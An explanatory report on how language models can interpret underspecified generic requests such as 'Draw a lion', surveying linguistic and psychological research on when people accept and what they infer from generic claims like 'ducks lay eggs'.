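# How language models should read underspecified generic requests

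## What is an underspecified generic request?

A generic request is a question, order or commission whose content depends on an unqualified category term, meaning a noun such as "lions" or "a nurse" with no number or detail to narrow it. People often send such requests to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text and, increasingly, pictures and actions. Examples include "Draw a lion", "What should I tell my guests about sharks?", "Write a story about a nurse" and "Archive newsletters". Most people would act on any of these without asking for more detail, but none of them specifies what a good response would contain.

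"Draw a lion" doesn't specify the lion's sex or age, and so whether it has a mane, nor does it specify the lion's posture, its surroundings or the style of the picture. In *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) catalogued such gaps in the descriptions people give to image generators. They call some of these gaps unmarked defaults, meaning details so ordinary that nobody mentions them, such as where the light comes from or whether the people in a scene wear clothes. Other gaps are objects that an event implies, such as whatever a monkey uses to cut a cake. Others depend on place and culture. In "a woman eating breakfast beside her pet", for example, what counts as breakfast or as a pet varies from country to country. Any description of reasonable length has such gaps, so users cannot avoid them by writing more carefully.

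The shark question doesn't specify which of several hundred species the user has in mind, which facts matter, or whether the guests are about to swim or visit an aquarium. The nurse has no sex, age, country or employer until the writer supplies them. Whoever carries out "Archive newsletters", which looks the most complete of the four requests, must decide whether a shop's weekly offers count, whether to spare the one newsletter the user reads every morning, and whether to archive newsletters that arrive later as well as those in today's inbox.

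### Generics and how to recognise them

The word "generic" comes from linguistics, where it refers to a sentence that generalises about a category without specifying how many members it covers, such as "tigers are striped", "ducks lay eggs" or "ticks carry Lyme disease". Quantified sentences, which use words like "all", "most" or "some", do specify this, at least roughly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* illustrates the difference with an example that goes back to the linguist Greg Carlson. "Most ravens are black" can answer the question "how many ravens are black?", but "ravens are black" cannot.

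A reader also cannot work out the missing quantity from the facts. Linguists and psychologists use "prevalence" for the share of a category's members that have a property, and the prevalence behind accepted generics varies widely. "Dogs are mammals" seems to require that every dog be a mammal. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although only mature females lay them, and people accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only about one tick in a hundred does. Yet they reject "humans are right-handed" and "books are paperbacks", although over ninety per cent of humans are right-handed and over eighty per cent of books are paperbacks. Cohen (2022), in *Genericity*, adds "Frenchmen eat horsemeat" and "Bulgarians are good weightlifters", which most people would accept although few Frenchmen and very few Bulgarians fit the description. Theories disagree about what makes such sentences true, but the sentences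 plainly do not all contain an unstated "most".

Generics also differ from sentences about particular individuals, even when the two have the same grammar. "Tigers are striped" is a generic, but "tigers are on the front lawn" is about particular tigers and means much the same as "some tigers are on the front lawn". Linguists have two standard tests for telling such sentences apart. The first is to replace the noun with a more general one. "Tigers are on the front lawn" implies that animals are on the front lawn, but "tigers are striped" does not imply that animals are striped. The second is to insert "usually". This hardly changes the meaning of "tigers are striped", but it turns "tigers are on the front lawn" into a claim about tigers' habits.

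The "usually" test helps to separate generalisations from reports about individuals, but it does not show that a generic means the same as its "usually" version. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" goes better with "sometimes", and the false generic "books are paperbacks" becomes true when "usually" is added.

English has three main forms for generics: the bare plural ("tigers are striped"), the singular with "a" ("a tiger is striped") and the singular with "the" ("the tiger is striped"). All three also have non-generic uses. For example, "a tiger is on the front lawn" and "the tiger is on the front lawn" are about individuals. According to Cohen, every known human language has generics, but none has a construction used only for them. The three forms are not interchangeable. Krifka's *Definitional Generics* discusses the linguist John Lawler's 1973 observation that "a madrigal is popular" sounds odd,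 although "madrigals are popular" and "a madrigal is polyphonic" are both fine. The form with "a" seems to suit properties that help define the kind.

In a statement, the rest of the sentence usually shows which interpretation the speaker intends. Carlson proposed in 1977 that lasting properties favour the generic interpretation ("students are intelligent") and temporary properties favour the particular one ("students are drunk"). This clue is usually reliable, but many requests lack it. The phrase "about sharks" attributes no property to sharks, so whoever answers has to choose one.

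"Draw a lion" is further still from a generic sentence, because it asks for an instance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* (2004) gives the example of a museum label for a painting by Guercino: "this must be the portrait of a specific dog". The label would be pointless unless a painter could also draw a dog without drawing any particular dog, by making one up. D'Ambrosio, in *Depictive Verbs and the Nature of Perception*, accordingly analyses "draw a dog" as "draw a picture of a dog". The wider-noun test gives the same result, since anyone who has drawn a lion has drawn an animal, whereas a user who orders "Archive newsletters" has not ordered "Archive e-mails". "Draw a lion" is still a generic request, because the artist must rely on some idea of what lions are like to carry it out.

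### Readings, defaults and stereotypes

In *The Mark of the Plural*, an essay on generics about race, the philosophers Wodak and Leslie distinguish three kinds of generic by how the property relates to the category. "Cars have radios" is a majority generic, true because most cars happen to have one. "Tigers are striped" is a characteristic generic because having stripes is part of being a tiger. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is a striking generic, which people accept because the virus is dangerous, although fewer than one mosquito in a hundred carries it.

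An unqualified category term in a request allows the same three readings. On the majority reading, the term concerns what most members are like. On the characteristic reading, it concerns what is part of being that kind of thing, even if few members show it. (Wodak and Leslie describe characteristic properties as widespread, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on generics also includes properties that only some members have, such as the lion's mane and the duck's eggs. The wider usage is more useful for requests.) On the striking reading, it concerns a dangerous or remarkable property that may be rare. The guests might hear how large most sharks grow, that sharks are fish with skeletons of cartilage, or that sharks attack swimmers. All three answers are defensible, but they would give the guests different ideas of the animal.

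A default reading is the interpretation that a reader or a model adopts when neither wording nor context selects another. Theorists have used "default" in several senses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics* lists among them the statistically common interpretation, the predictable one, the salient one and the one that comes to mind automatically. Theorists don't agree on which of these matters. For a language model, the statistical sense is the easiest to observe, since anyone can send "Draw a lion" a hundred times and count how many of the lions have manes. Such a default is also easy to cancel, in principle, by changing "lion" to "lioness". People rely on defaults because, as the linguist Stephen Levinson puts it, "What is expressed simply is stereotypically exemplified", so a speaker who wants an ordinary lion can just ask for a lion.

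Levinson's "stereotypically" means roughly "in the normal way", but psychologists use "stereotype" to mean a widely shared belief that members of a social group have some property, whether or not the belief is accurate. A default reading can match a stereotype, as when a model makes a nurse a woman whenever the user doesn't specify the nurse's sex. But a belief can be common without the corresponding generic being true, or the reverse. A widespread belief that snakes are slimy would not make "snakes are slimy" true. Cohen points out that "primary school teachers are female" is not true as a generic, even though most primary school teachers are women, which fits the stereotype.

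### Underspecification, ambiguity and vagueness

An underspecified request need not be ambiguous or vague in the narrow senses that philosophers of language give those words. An expression is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning, as "bat" does for the animal and the piece of sports equipment. It is vague if it has borderline cases, as "bald" does. It is underspecified if its meaning is clear but leaves some detail open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of "aunt", which has one meaning but leaves open whether she is a mother's sister or a father's sister. Similarly, "nurse" has one meaning that covers both men and women.

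People easily mistake underspecification for ambiguity when the unspecified detail falls into two or three obvious categories. The same encyclopedia entry describes an order for filet mignon, which does not specify whether the meat should be cooked. A diner who gets it raw will protest that this was not what the order meant, but a butcher's customer will not. "Filet mignon" has the same meaning in both places, and the setting determines whether the meat should be cooked. A language model often receives a request without knowing the setting.

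The distinction affects what can go wrong. A model that misreads "bat" draws the wrong thing. Any picture of a lion satisfies "Draw a lion", though some may suit the user's purpose better than others. Two sensible people may set the boundary of a vague term in different places without either being mistaken. One request can raise all three problems. In "Archive newsletters", "archive" may mean moving messages out of the inbox or saving them to long-term storage, "newsletter" has borderline cases, and the user hasn't specified senders or dates.

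Terminology varies. *Ambiguity and vagueness*, a handbook chapter, treats the two as distinct phenomena with different causes, while some cognitive linguists use "vagueness" for what this report calls underspecification. Computer scientists tend to use "underspecification" more broadly, to cover ambiguity as well. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) apply it to any question that can't be given a single interpretation without more context. They distinguish four kinds: questions with a missing component ("what's the capital?"), an unclear word or reference (a question about "the Giants", who may play football or baseball), an unclear perspective (whether a war "broke out" politically or militarily) and an unclear standard (the "best" smartwatches).

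Underspecification in this broad sense is common even in the questions that researchers use to test models. Huang and colleagues prompted an existing model to sort questions from four well-known test sets. It marked 15.9 per cent as underspecified in TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and 53.4 per cent in FRAMES, a harder set. These shares are rough because the model matched expert labels only 77 per cent of the time. The researchers then had models rewrite the underspecified questions. On one test set, the score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rose from 34.6 to 51.8 per cent. That gain is an upper bound because the rewriting models had seen the correct answers. All the questions also had a single expected answer, unlike a generic request such as "Write a story about a nurse".

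### Four types of generic request

Generic requests also differ in what the user wants back. "What should I tell my guests about sharks?" is a question about a kind. The reply will make claims about sharks that could be false, and a good reply makes true claims that are worth passing on.

A user who says "Draw a lion" or "Write a story about a nurse" wants one particular lion or nurse, which can be imaginary. A picture of a lioness is no more false than a picture of a male lion. The choice between them still matters, but the user can't check it against the facts the way they could check a claim about sharks.

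When a user says "Archive newsletters", they give the model a rule that also covers messages neither of them has seen yet. Such a rule can hold before anything falls under it. Cohen makes the same point about a generic saying that members of a club help each other in emergencies, which may be true even if no emergency has ever occurred. A mistake in applying the rule affects a particular message, such as one the user needed and now cannot find.

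Finally, a user may ask the model to restate someone else's text, for instance by summarizing a health leaflet that says "ticks carry Lyme disease". The model has to preserve the original claim, and changing it to "most ticks carry Lyme disease" would make a sound warning false. Writers also make the opposite mistake and drop a quantifier. Wodak and Leslie quote the historian Richard J. Evans, who complained in a review of a book on Nazi Germany that statements about "some Germans" turned into statements about "Germans" within a few pages.

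Real requests mix these types. For example, someone who wants a story about a nurse for a careers leaflet is asking for an instance, but expects readers to learn from it what nurses do.

### How a model comes to have default readings

A language model's default readings arise mostly in two stages of training. Developers first train the model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, and the model picks up which details tend to accompany which nouns. Text is a skewed record of the world, because writers leave out much of what they expect readers to assume. It is also full of generalisations. Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2025), in *MGEN*, searched 23 per cent of the documents in one collection of training text and extracted almost 3.2 million generics, even though they looked only for bare plurals near the start of a sentence. Leaving aside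 words such as "the", the most common word in these generics was "people", which was not among the fifty most common in a sample of the documents around them. "Women" and "children" were frequent too. In the second stage, people compare or rate the model's replies, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. If raters prefer maned lions, the model produces them more often, even though nobody decided that "a lion" should mean a male. The two stages can favour different readings. If most nurses in the text are women, the first stage favours a female nurse, but the second favours a mixture if the developer has told raters to reward variety.

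## When do people accept a claim about a whole category?

To answer "What should I tell my guests about sharks?", a model has to judge which claims hold for sharks in general. People make such judgements easily, but nobody has yet found a simple rule that they follow. Prevalence alone doesn't explain these judgements. People accept "ducks lay eggs" and reject "ducks are female", although only females lay eggs, so at least as many ducks are female as lay eggs. They also accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" and reject "books are paperbacks", although few mosquitoes carry the virus and most books are paperbacks. Even when every member of a category has a property, the general claim can be false. Sterken (2015), in *Generics in Context*, discusses the sentence "Supreme Court justices have even social security numbers", which would not become true just because all the justices happened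 to have even numbers.

Philosophers and linguists mostly ask what makes generics true, while psychologists ask when people accept them. The answers can differ, because people sometimes accept false sentences. Sterken, for instance, thinks people are mistaken to accept the sentence about mosquitoes and the virus. But both groups test their theories against much the same examples.

### Normality and silent restriction

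One group of theories explains generics by what is normal for a category. In the version that Asher, Morreau and Pelletier developed in the 1990s, "Ks are F" is true exactly when each K would be F if things went as normally as possible for it in that respect. This works well for "dogs have four legs". A dog that lost a leg in an accident would have four if nothing had gone wrong, so it doesn't count against the sentence.

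Mosquitoes and ducks are harder to fit in, because a mosquito without the virus is normal, and so is a drake. Pelletier and Asher replied that listeners silently restrict "ducks" to females when they hear "ducks lay eggs". But then listeners should be able to do the same with "ducks are female", which would make it true. They could also restrict "ducks" to males and accept "ducks don't lay eggs".

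Defenders of restriction answer that the property itself determines which members of the category the claim covers. In a later version by Asher and Pelletier, "ducks lay eggs" means that the ducks that reproduce do so by laying eggs, rather than in some other way. Sterken similarly argues that "lay eggs" presupposes that the conversation is about animals that bear young somehow, whereas "are female" does not. On both proposals, "ducks are female" is not restricted to the ducks that would make it true.

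Psychologists have tested whether people restrict categories in this way. Cimpian, Gelman and Brandone (2010) told participants that "Dontrets have long tails" and asked which of two sets of eight cartoon animals were the Dontrets. Half the animals in each set had long tails, spread evenly across males and females in one set and limited to one sex in the other. People who silently restrict a generic to one sex should prefer the set where every member of that sex has a long tail, but participants showed no preference. They did prefer a set in which all the adults and none of the young had long tails, apparently because they know that many animals develop such features as they mature.

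In *Ducks lay eggs and lions have manes*, Passanisi, Pace and colleagues (2021) invented four animals that each came in two forms, such as a brown bird and a yellow one. They told some of their fifty Italian students that the two forms were male and female, and the others that they were two varieties that interbred freely. The first group was no more willing than the second to accept a generic about a feature of one form, and a follow-up study had the same result. The first study was large enough to detect a big difference but could have missed a small one.

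According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on generics, Khemlani, Leslie and Glucksberg (2012) found that people think an arbitrary duck is more likely to lay eggs than to be female. This is impossible, since only female ducks lay eggs, and it suggests that people who accept "ducks lay eggs" are not thinking only of females. They seem to attribute egg-laying to ducks in general and forget about the males. Most of the evidence is against the view that people silently restrict such claims to one sex, but the question is still open, because Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and Stockall (2013) reported some evidence for it.

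The philosopher Bernhard Nickel, who defends a normality account, has shown that what counts as normal also depends on the conversation. Doberman puppies have floppy ears, which breeders cut into points. "Dobermans have floppy ears" is true in a discussion of how dogs evolved and false in a discussion of what different breeds look like. A normality account therefore also has to explain how listeners know which kind of normality is relevant.

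### Comparing probabilities

Cohen's theory uses probabilities instead of normality. Under this theory, a generic can be true in two ways. Here K is the category, F is the property, Alt(F) is the set of properties relevant in the context, including F, and Alt(K) is the set of comparable categories.

Absolute: P(F | K and some property in Alt(F)) > 0.5

Relative: P(F | K and some property in Alt(F)) > P(F | Alt(K) and some property in Alt(F))

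"Tigers are striped" is true in the absolute way. The alternatives to stripes are other coat patterns, such as spots, and a tiger with some coat pattern is more likely than not to be striped. If the alternatives to laying eggs are other ways of bearing young, the formula excludes drakes, and "ducks lay eggs" is true in the same way. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is true only in the relative way, because a random mosquito is more likely to carry the virus than a random insect of another kind.

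The absolute condition alone would make "bees are sterile" true, since most bees are sterile workers. Cohen therefore added a homogeneity constraint, which requires the condition to hold in every salient subdivision of the category. Queens are a salient subdivision of bees and are rarely sterile, so the sentence is false. The constraint also rules out "books are paperbacks", because encyclopaedias and some other kinds of book are usually hardbacks.

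Critics have found counterexamples to Cohen's account. Leslie points out that humans are more likely to be autistic than other mammals, which should make "humans are autistic" true on the relative reading. She also imagines a world in which fleas carry the West Nile virus slightly more often than mosquitoes do and outnumber all other insects. A random mosquito would then be less likely to carry the virus than a random other insect, so Cohen's formula would make "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" false, even though people could still catch the virus from a mosquito bite. Cimpian, Gelman and Brandone found that adults readily accept generics about a property that only one salient part of the category has, which is a problem for the homogeneity constraint.

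In Nickel's counterexample, the share of excellent sailors is higher among the Dutch than among the Germans or the French, but most Dutch sailors are very bad. "Dutchmen are good sailors" then seems false, although it meets the relative condition just as "Bulgarians are good weightlifters" does. The Bulgarian sentence has even more exceptions, but those people don't lift weights at all, whereas the Dutch exceptions are conspicuously bad sailors.

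Other theorists have replaced Cohen's cut-off points with a scale. In *Generics and Alternatives* (2020), Kochari, van Rooij and Schulz propose that how assertable "Ks are F" is depends on the prevalence of F among Ks minus its prevalence among the alternatives. If ninety per cent of Canadians and ninety per cent of everyone else are right-handed, "Canadians are right-handed" scores zero, which explains why it sounds wrong. But if one per cent of mosquitoes and no other insects carry a virus, "Mosquitoes carry the virus" scores only 0.01, so the difference in prevalence can't by itself explain why people accept the sentence.

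### Properties that belong to the kind

On Leslie's account, people's acceptance of a generic depends on the property and the kind of exceptions, as well as how many exceptions there are. A male duck is an exception to "ducks lay eggs" only because he doesn't lay any. He is an exception to "ducks are female" because he has another definite property, being male. Leslie calls this second kind of exception positive and argues that it leads people to reject a generic. Hardbacks are positive exceptions to "books are paperbacks", and Nickel's bad sailors fit the same pattern.

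According to Leslie, how many members of a category must have a property for a generic to be true depends on what people expect of that type of category. People expect an animal species to have some way of reproducing and of feeding its young. A generic that supplies one of these details, such as "ducks lay eggs", can be true even if most members are exceptions. For a striking property, such as carrying a deadly virus, a few cases are enough if the other members are disposed to have it too, as any mosquito could pick up the virus. Any other property must be shared by nearly every member.

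Passanisi and colleagues found some support for the point about expectations. In their later studies, people accepted generics about a trait of one sex more readily when the trait concerned reproduction, as in "ducks lay eggs", than when it concerned appearance, as in "deer have antlers".

The rule about positive exceptions is less secure. Ryu, Yang and Park (2022), in *Flexible Acceptance Condition of Generics from a Probabilistic Viewpoint*, asked American adults to rate 84 generics from −3 ("definitely reject") to +3 ("definitely accept"). "Eggshells are white" averaged +1.63, although brown eggs are a familiar and definite exception. "Books are paperbacks", which philosophers treat as plainly false, averaged +0.97. Some of the standard judgements in this literature may reflect theorists' intuitions more than the public's.

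The psychologist Sandeep Prasada and colleagues asked people how properties are connected to categories. People agree that an airplane has wings because it is an airplane, but not that a car has a radio because it is a car. Prasada calls the first link a principled connection and the second a statistical one. Prevalence doesn't explain the difference, since most airplanes have wings and most cars have radios. A property can have a principled connection to a category even if only some members have it. People agree that lions have manes because they are lions, even though lionesses have none. Striking generics such as "pit bulls maul children" involve neither kind of connection. Prasada and colleagues concluded that people see a causal link in these cases, as if something about the kind tended to produce the harm.

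People accept some types of generic more often than others. *Generalizing About Striking Properties* (Lazaridou-Chatzigoga, Katsos and Stockall, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which adults accepted or rejected sentences of several types. They accepted 96 per cent of generics about characteristic properties that most members of a category have, 85 per cent of those about characteristic properties that a minority have, and 77 per cent of striking generics.

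Prasada's distinction corresponds closely to the difference between the characteristic and majority readings of a request. An illustrator asked for "a car" will include wheels but needn't think about the radio. The distinction is limited as a theory of acceptance because it doesn't identify the principled connections in advance. Researchers have to ask people which connections are principled, and their answers may draw on the same intuition that leads them to accept the generic.

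### The same sentence in different settings

Sterken argues that all the accounts so far are mistaken to look for conditions that a given sentence meets or fails to meet, because one sentence can make different claims on different occasions. Linguists often assume that generics contain a silent word, Gen, that works somewhat like "usually" or "always". Sterken compares it to "that", which refers to whatever the speaker is pointing at. Gen similarly takes its meaning from the setting, which determines both which members are relevant and how many of them must have the property.

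Sterken's example is "cats are black". If parents say it while teaching a child what cats are, it seems to claim that all cats are black, and is false. If a pupil says it after the teacher has asked what colours cats are, it claims only that some cats are black, and is true. She doesn't think such sentences are ambiguous. Some linguists hold that "cabs are yellow" has two meanings, a description of cabs and a rule about them. If so, "cabs are yellow, but they are not yellow" should be consistent when the first half has one meaning and the second half has the other, yet it sounds like a contradiction.

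Some generics seem to mean the same thing in every context. "Horses are mammals" always seems to be about all horses. Sterken attributes this to speakers' shared belief that if one horse is a mammal, all are. A listener who knew that the speaker thought some cats were mammals and others reptiles would be less sure what the speaker meant by "Horses are mammals".

Critics usually object that the theory allows too much. If Gen can mean whatever a speaker intends and a well-informed listener could recognise, then some context should make "tigers don't have stripes" true of ordinary tigers, but none seems to. Sterken hasn't specified which meanings Gen can take. Still, the cat and Doberman examples are good evidence that context matters. They also mean that when a language model receives a question about cats without context, the missing context may be part of what the user is asking.

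### Weighing prevalence against diagnosticity

Ryu and colleagues collected their ratings to measure how prevalence combines with cue validity. Cue validity is how likely it is, among comparable things, that one with the property belongs to the category. Having a mane has high cue validity for lions, because an animal with a mane is quite likely to be a lion. Being male has low cue validity, because there are male animals of every kind.

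A group of 360 people rated how acceptable the sentences were and said what they had compared the category with. For "dolls wear dresses", most had compared dolls with other toys. Another 96 people then rated either prevalence (for example, how likely a duck they came across would be to lay eggs) or cue validity (how likely an egg-laying bird was to be a duck). When the question was restricted to toys, the cue validity of "dolls wear dresses" was 2.00 on a scale from −3 to +3, whereas Prasada and colleagues had measured it at 0.47 without that restriction. This difference may be why Prasada's team doubted that cue validity could explain people's acceptance of generics about rare properties, while Ryu's team found that it did.

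For the twenty sentences that place one category inside another, such as "dogs are mammals", acceptance mostly followed prevalence. For the 64 sentences that attribute a property to a category, the best-fitting equation was

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

where A is acceptability from −3 to +3, P is prevalence from 0 to 100, and C is cue validity from −3 to +3. The last term means that each quantity matters less when the other is high. At a cue validity of −1, ten more points of prevalence raise acceptability by 0.5. At a cue validity of 2.5, they raise it by only 0.15.

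"Mosquitoes carry malaria" is the clearest case of a rare but diagnostic property. Participants put its prevalence at 23.61 and its cue validity at 2.26. The equation gives −1.81 + 0.94 + 2.62 − 0.53, or about +1.2, which predicts that people will accept the sentence, and they did. "Canadians are right-handed" had a prevalence of 72.22 and a cue validity of −0.29. The equation gives −1.81 + 2.89 − 0.34 + 0.21, or about +1.0, which also predicts acceptance, but participants rejected the sentence. The table compares the equation's results with the average ratings for these and four other sentences.

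| Sentence | Prevalence | Cue validity | Equation gives | People's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquitoes carry malaria | 24 | 2.3 | +1.2 | +2.3 |
| Lions have manes | 60 | 2.2 | +1.8 | +1.5 |
| Ducks lay eggs | 70 | 0.5 | +1.2 | +2.8 |
| Ducks are female | 52 | −0.9 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Canadians are right-handed | 72 | −0.3 | +1.0 | −0.9 |
| Engineers are male | 69 | 0.4 | +1.1 | −1.3 |

The equation gives the right result for ducks, but partly because it uses the participants' mistaken estimates. They thought that 70 per cent of ducks lay eggs but only 52 per cent are female. They also expected about half of all ticks to carry Lyme disease, when very few do. Some generics are less puzzling when compared with what people believe than with the real statistics. Ryu and colleagues suggest that such beliefs come from experience, including pictures, where maned lions are far more common than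 in the wild.

The worst errors are for sentences about people. Participants rejected "engineers are male", "teachers are female" and "humans are over 3 years old", as well as the sentence about Canadians, even though they estimated the prevalence of each at above 60 per cent. Ryu and colleagues suggest that people can easily think of human exceptions and that they may not want to endorse a stereotype. Neither explanation fully accounts for the data, because participants firmly accepted "US presidents are over 35", which is also about people.

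Prasada's idea of a characteristic property explains both results. The US constitution requires presidents to be at least 35, so their age is connected to their office, whereas being right-handed has nothing to do with being Canadian. Characteristicness would therefore lower the rating for Canadians but not for presidents. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics* that prevalence and cue validity account for 55 per cent of the variation in people's ratings of the 64 sentences, which leaves room for other factors such as characteristicness. They tested characteristicness on language models rather than people, and nearly all the models rated right-handedness as uncharacteristic of Canadians.

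### Do dangerous properties need less evidence?

The equation has no term for danger, yet it correctly predicts that people accept "mosquitoes carry malaria". This is a problem for a striking reading, because the best-known examples of dangerous properties are also diagnostic. Mosquitoes are unusual in carrying malaria, as sharks are in attacking swimmers. To find out whether danger itself matters, researchers have to vary it independently of diagnosticity.

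Leslie argues that people should generalise quickly from a few bad cases, because needlessly avoiding a harmless animal does little harm, whereas approaching a dangerous one can be fatal. Van Rooij and Schulz built this into a formula. They divide the difference in prevalence between the category and its alternatives by the share of the alternatives that lack the property, then multiply the result by the property's emotional impact. The impact is 1 for harmless properties and higher for dangerous ones. If one per cent of mosquitoes and no other insects carry a virus, the impact would have to be 50 for "mosquitoes carry the virus" to score as high as a claim about a harmless property that half the category and none of the alternatives have.

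Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010) told participants how many members of an invented animal species had some property. At low prevalence, participants accepted generics about dangerous and distinctive properties more often than generics about neutral ones. At high prevalence, they accepted both. Later writers often cite this result, but even the dangerous generics were only weakly acceptable at low prevalence. Bian and Cimpian (2021) repeated the work and found a smaller effect, too small to explain why people accept generics about rare dangers.

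Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, ran three experiments with animals that supposedly live on the Galápagos islands. In the first, 329 participants looked at grids of 25 animals, some of which had a harmless property such as dark blue wings or a dangerous one such as being highly aggressive, and rated how assertable a generic about the animals was. Danger raised the ratings by about as much as three or four extra percentage points of prevalence. Replacing the pictures with vivid text, about a beetle sting that kills the skin, made little difference. In the third experiment, participants judged the sentences true or false, and danger had the same effect as nearly ten extra percentage points of prevalence. Danger was not enough to make people generally accept a generic about a rare property in any of the experiments.

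Mirabile and colleagues then asked 199 people about example sentences from the literature. All of them accepted "birds fly" and "dogs bark". For five generics about rare dangers, such as "sharks attack bathers", acceptance ranged from 47 to 96 per cent. Theorists had been trying to explain why people agree about these sentences, but for some of them people don't agree.

There is less evidence on human groups. In *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*, Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022) compared dangerous and neutral properties for invented animals and invented social groups, and found no significant effect of danger on whether people judged the generics true. Mirabile and colleagues objected that the 2022 study had excluded some participants partly because their answers showed an effect. When they included everyone, they found an effect equivalent to about five percentage points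 of prevalence.

The most careful test so far is *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable*, by Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues (2026). It was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected the data. They analysed answers from 175 Belgian psychology students, who read about pairs of alien groups. For each pair, a table showed how many members of each group had a certain property, and the students rated how justifiable a generic about one of the groups was. The property was either dangerous or harmless, and about 25, 50 or 75 per cent of that group had it. This share was about 20 percentage points higher than in the other group, the same, or about 20 points lower.

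Prevalence within the group had by far the largest effect. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average rating rose from −1.31 at low prevalence to −0.16 at intermediate prevalence and +1.40 at high prevalence. The comparison with the other group moved the average only from −0.15 to +0.11. Danger made a difference only when about half the group had the property, and then it raised the average only from −0.23 to −0.09. When Hermans and colleagues excluded 28 students who had guessed part of the study's purpose, the evidence that danger's effect depended on prevalence fell just short of significance. A model based on prevalence alone accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in ratings. None of the four rival formulas, which included the subtraction and the statistical part of van Rooij and Schulz's formula, accounted for more than 7 per cent.

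Hermans and colleagues suggest that people turn to considerations such as danger when the numbers don't make clear whether to accept a claim. The result doesn't refute the view that people accept "mosquitoes carry malaria" because the property is striking. The lowest prevalence in the experiment was about 25 per cent, far above the one per cent or less in the standard examples. The experiment also used invented aliens, which pose no threat to anyone, and presented the figures in a table, which encourages people to think about figures. The differences between groups were too small to test properly what happens when a property is nearly unique to one group.

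The wording of the question also matters. Participants in Mirabile's third experiment almost always called a neutral generic true when half the animals had the property, but Hermans's students, at the same prevalence, leaned slightly towards calling such a generic unjustifiable. People seem to set a higher standard when asked whether data justify a generic than when asked whether it is true. A language model summarising a study is arguably closer to the students' position.

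### A threshold that depends on context

Three of the researchers behind the alien experiment, Hoorens, Hermans and Bruckmüller, also proposed the Contextual-Statistical (ConStat) framework in *Why boys cry and don't cry* (2026). It combines statistics with context and assumes that people use generics to pass on information relevant to action.

According to ConStat, a listener first has to decide whether a generic is a description or a norm. Someone who rejects "boys don't cry" may be rejecting a rule about how boys should behave, even if the answer looks like a judgement about facts. A description can also be mainly about the category or the property. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" can be about what mosquitoes are like or where malaria comes from. The listener then intuitively compares the property's prevalence in the category with its prevalence in an alternative category. If no alternative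 comes to mind, the listener considers only the prevalence in the category itself. Finally, the prevalence has to exceed a threshold, which depends on what the generic states and implies. Context affects each of these steps.

The framework can accommodate most of the puzzles. Canadians are no more right-handed than anyone else, so the comparison counts against "Canadians are right-handed." The setting can change whether people accept a claim about Dobermans or black cats by changing the comparison or the threshold. The alien experiment would also fit if danger slightly lowers the threshold, because a small shift matters most when a property's prevalence is already close to it.

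The alien experiment fits less well with the claim that people compare categories by default. The students saw an alternative group every time but still relied mainly on prevalence in the group the sentence was about. The small differences between the groups may partly explain this. A bigger problem is that ConStat has no formula for the threshold, so it can explain almost any judgement after the fact but can't yet predict how many sharks would have to attack swimmers before people accepted the claim "sharks attack swimmers".

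## What does a hearer conclude from an unqualified claim?

Theories of acceptance explain how people judge whether a generic fits the facts about a category, but a hearer must infer those facts from the generic. A guest whose host says "sharks attack swimmers" must work out from that sentence alone how many sharks attack and how worried to be. People often conclude much more from a generic than they would have needed to know to accept it.

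### Weak evidence, strong conclusions

Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman showed in 2010 that people infer a higher percentage from a generic claim than they require to call it true. Participants read about invented animals from a remote island. Some were told that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of "lorches" had purple feathers, and then said whether "Lorches have purple feathers" was true. The percentages at which they called it true averaged about 69, though some people called it true at 30 or even 10 per cent. Others read only the generic and estimated the percentage, and their estimates averaged about 96. For "Most lorches have purple feathers", the two averages were almost identical, at about 77 and 78 per cent.

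If people accept generics on little evidence but infer a lot from them, generics could spread exaggerations without anyone lying. For example, a traveller who knows that a third of lorches have purple feathers might say "lorches have purple feathers", and a listener might conclude that nearly all of them do.

Cella and colleagues repeated the experiment with 112 American adults and again found a large gap. In a second study, they told some participants that the islanders were people and that the island was about the size of Alaska, so that nobody would picture one small tropical community. The gap was about as large for groups of people as for animals. With real scientific claims, participants in *Generics in science communication* similarly judged generic conclusions more generalizable than conclusions in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might".

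Hearers who accept a generic such as "ducks lay eggs" also apply it to individual ducks. Participants in Khemlani, Leslie and Glucksberg's study thought an arbitrary duck was more likely to lay eggs than to be female, yet they gave similar figures for the share of all ducks that lay eggs and the share that are female. So they don't seem to have judged the arbitrary duck just by recalling a percentage for all ducks.

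### Is the asymmetry special to generics?

The figure of 69 per cent is an average of all the prevalence levels at which people accepted the generic, not the lowest level at which they accepted it. Someone who answered "true" at 50, 70 and 90 per cent would score 70, although 50 per cent was enough. Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues object in *Giving Generic Language Another Thought* that this method could hide an asymmetry for "most" between the prevalence people require and the prevalence they infer. A person who takes "most" to mean "more than half" will answer "true" at 70 and 90 per cent and score 80, which is close to what people infer from "most", even though that person would have accepted the sentence at 51 per cent.

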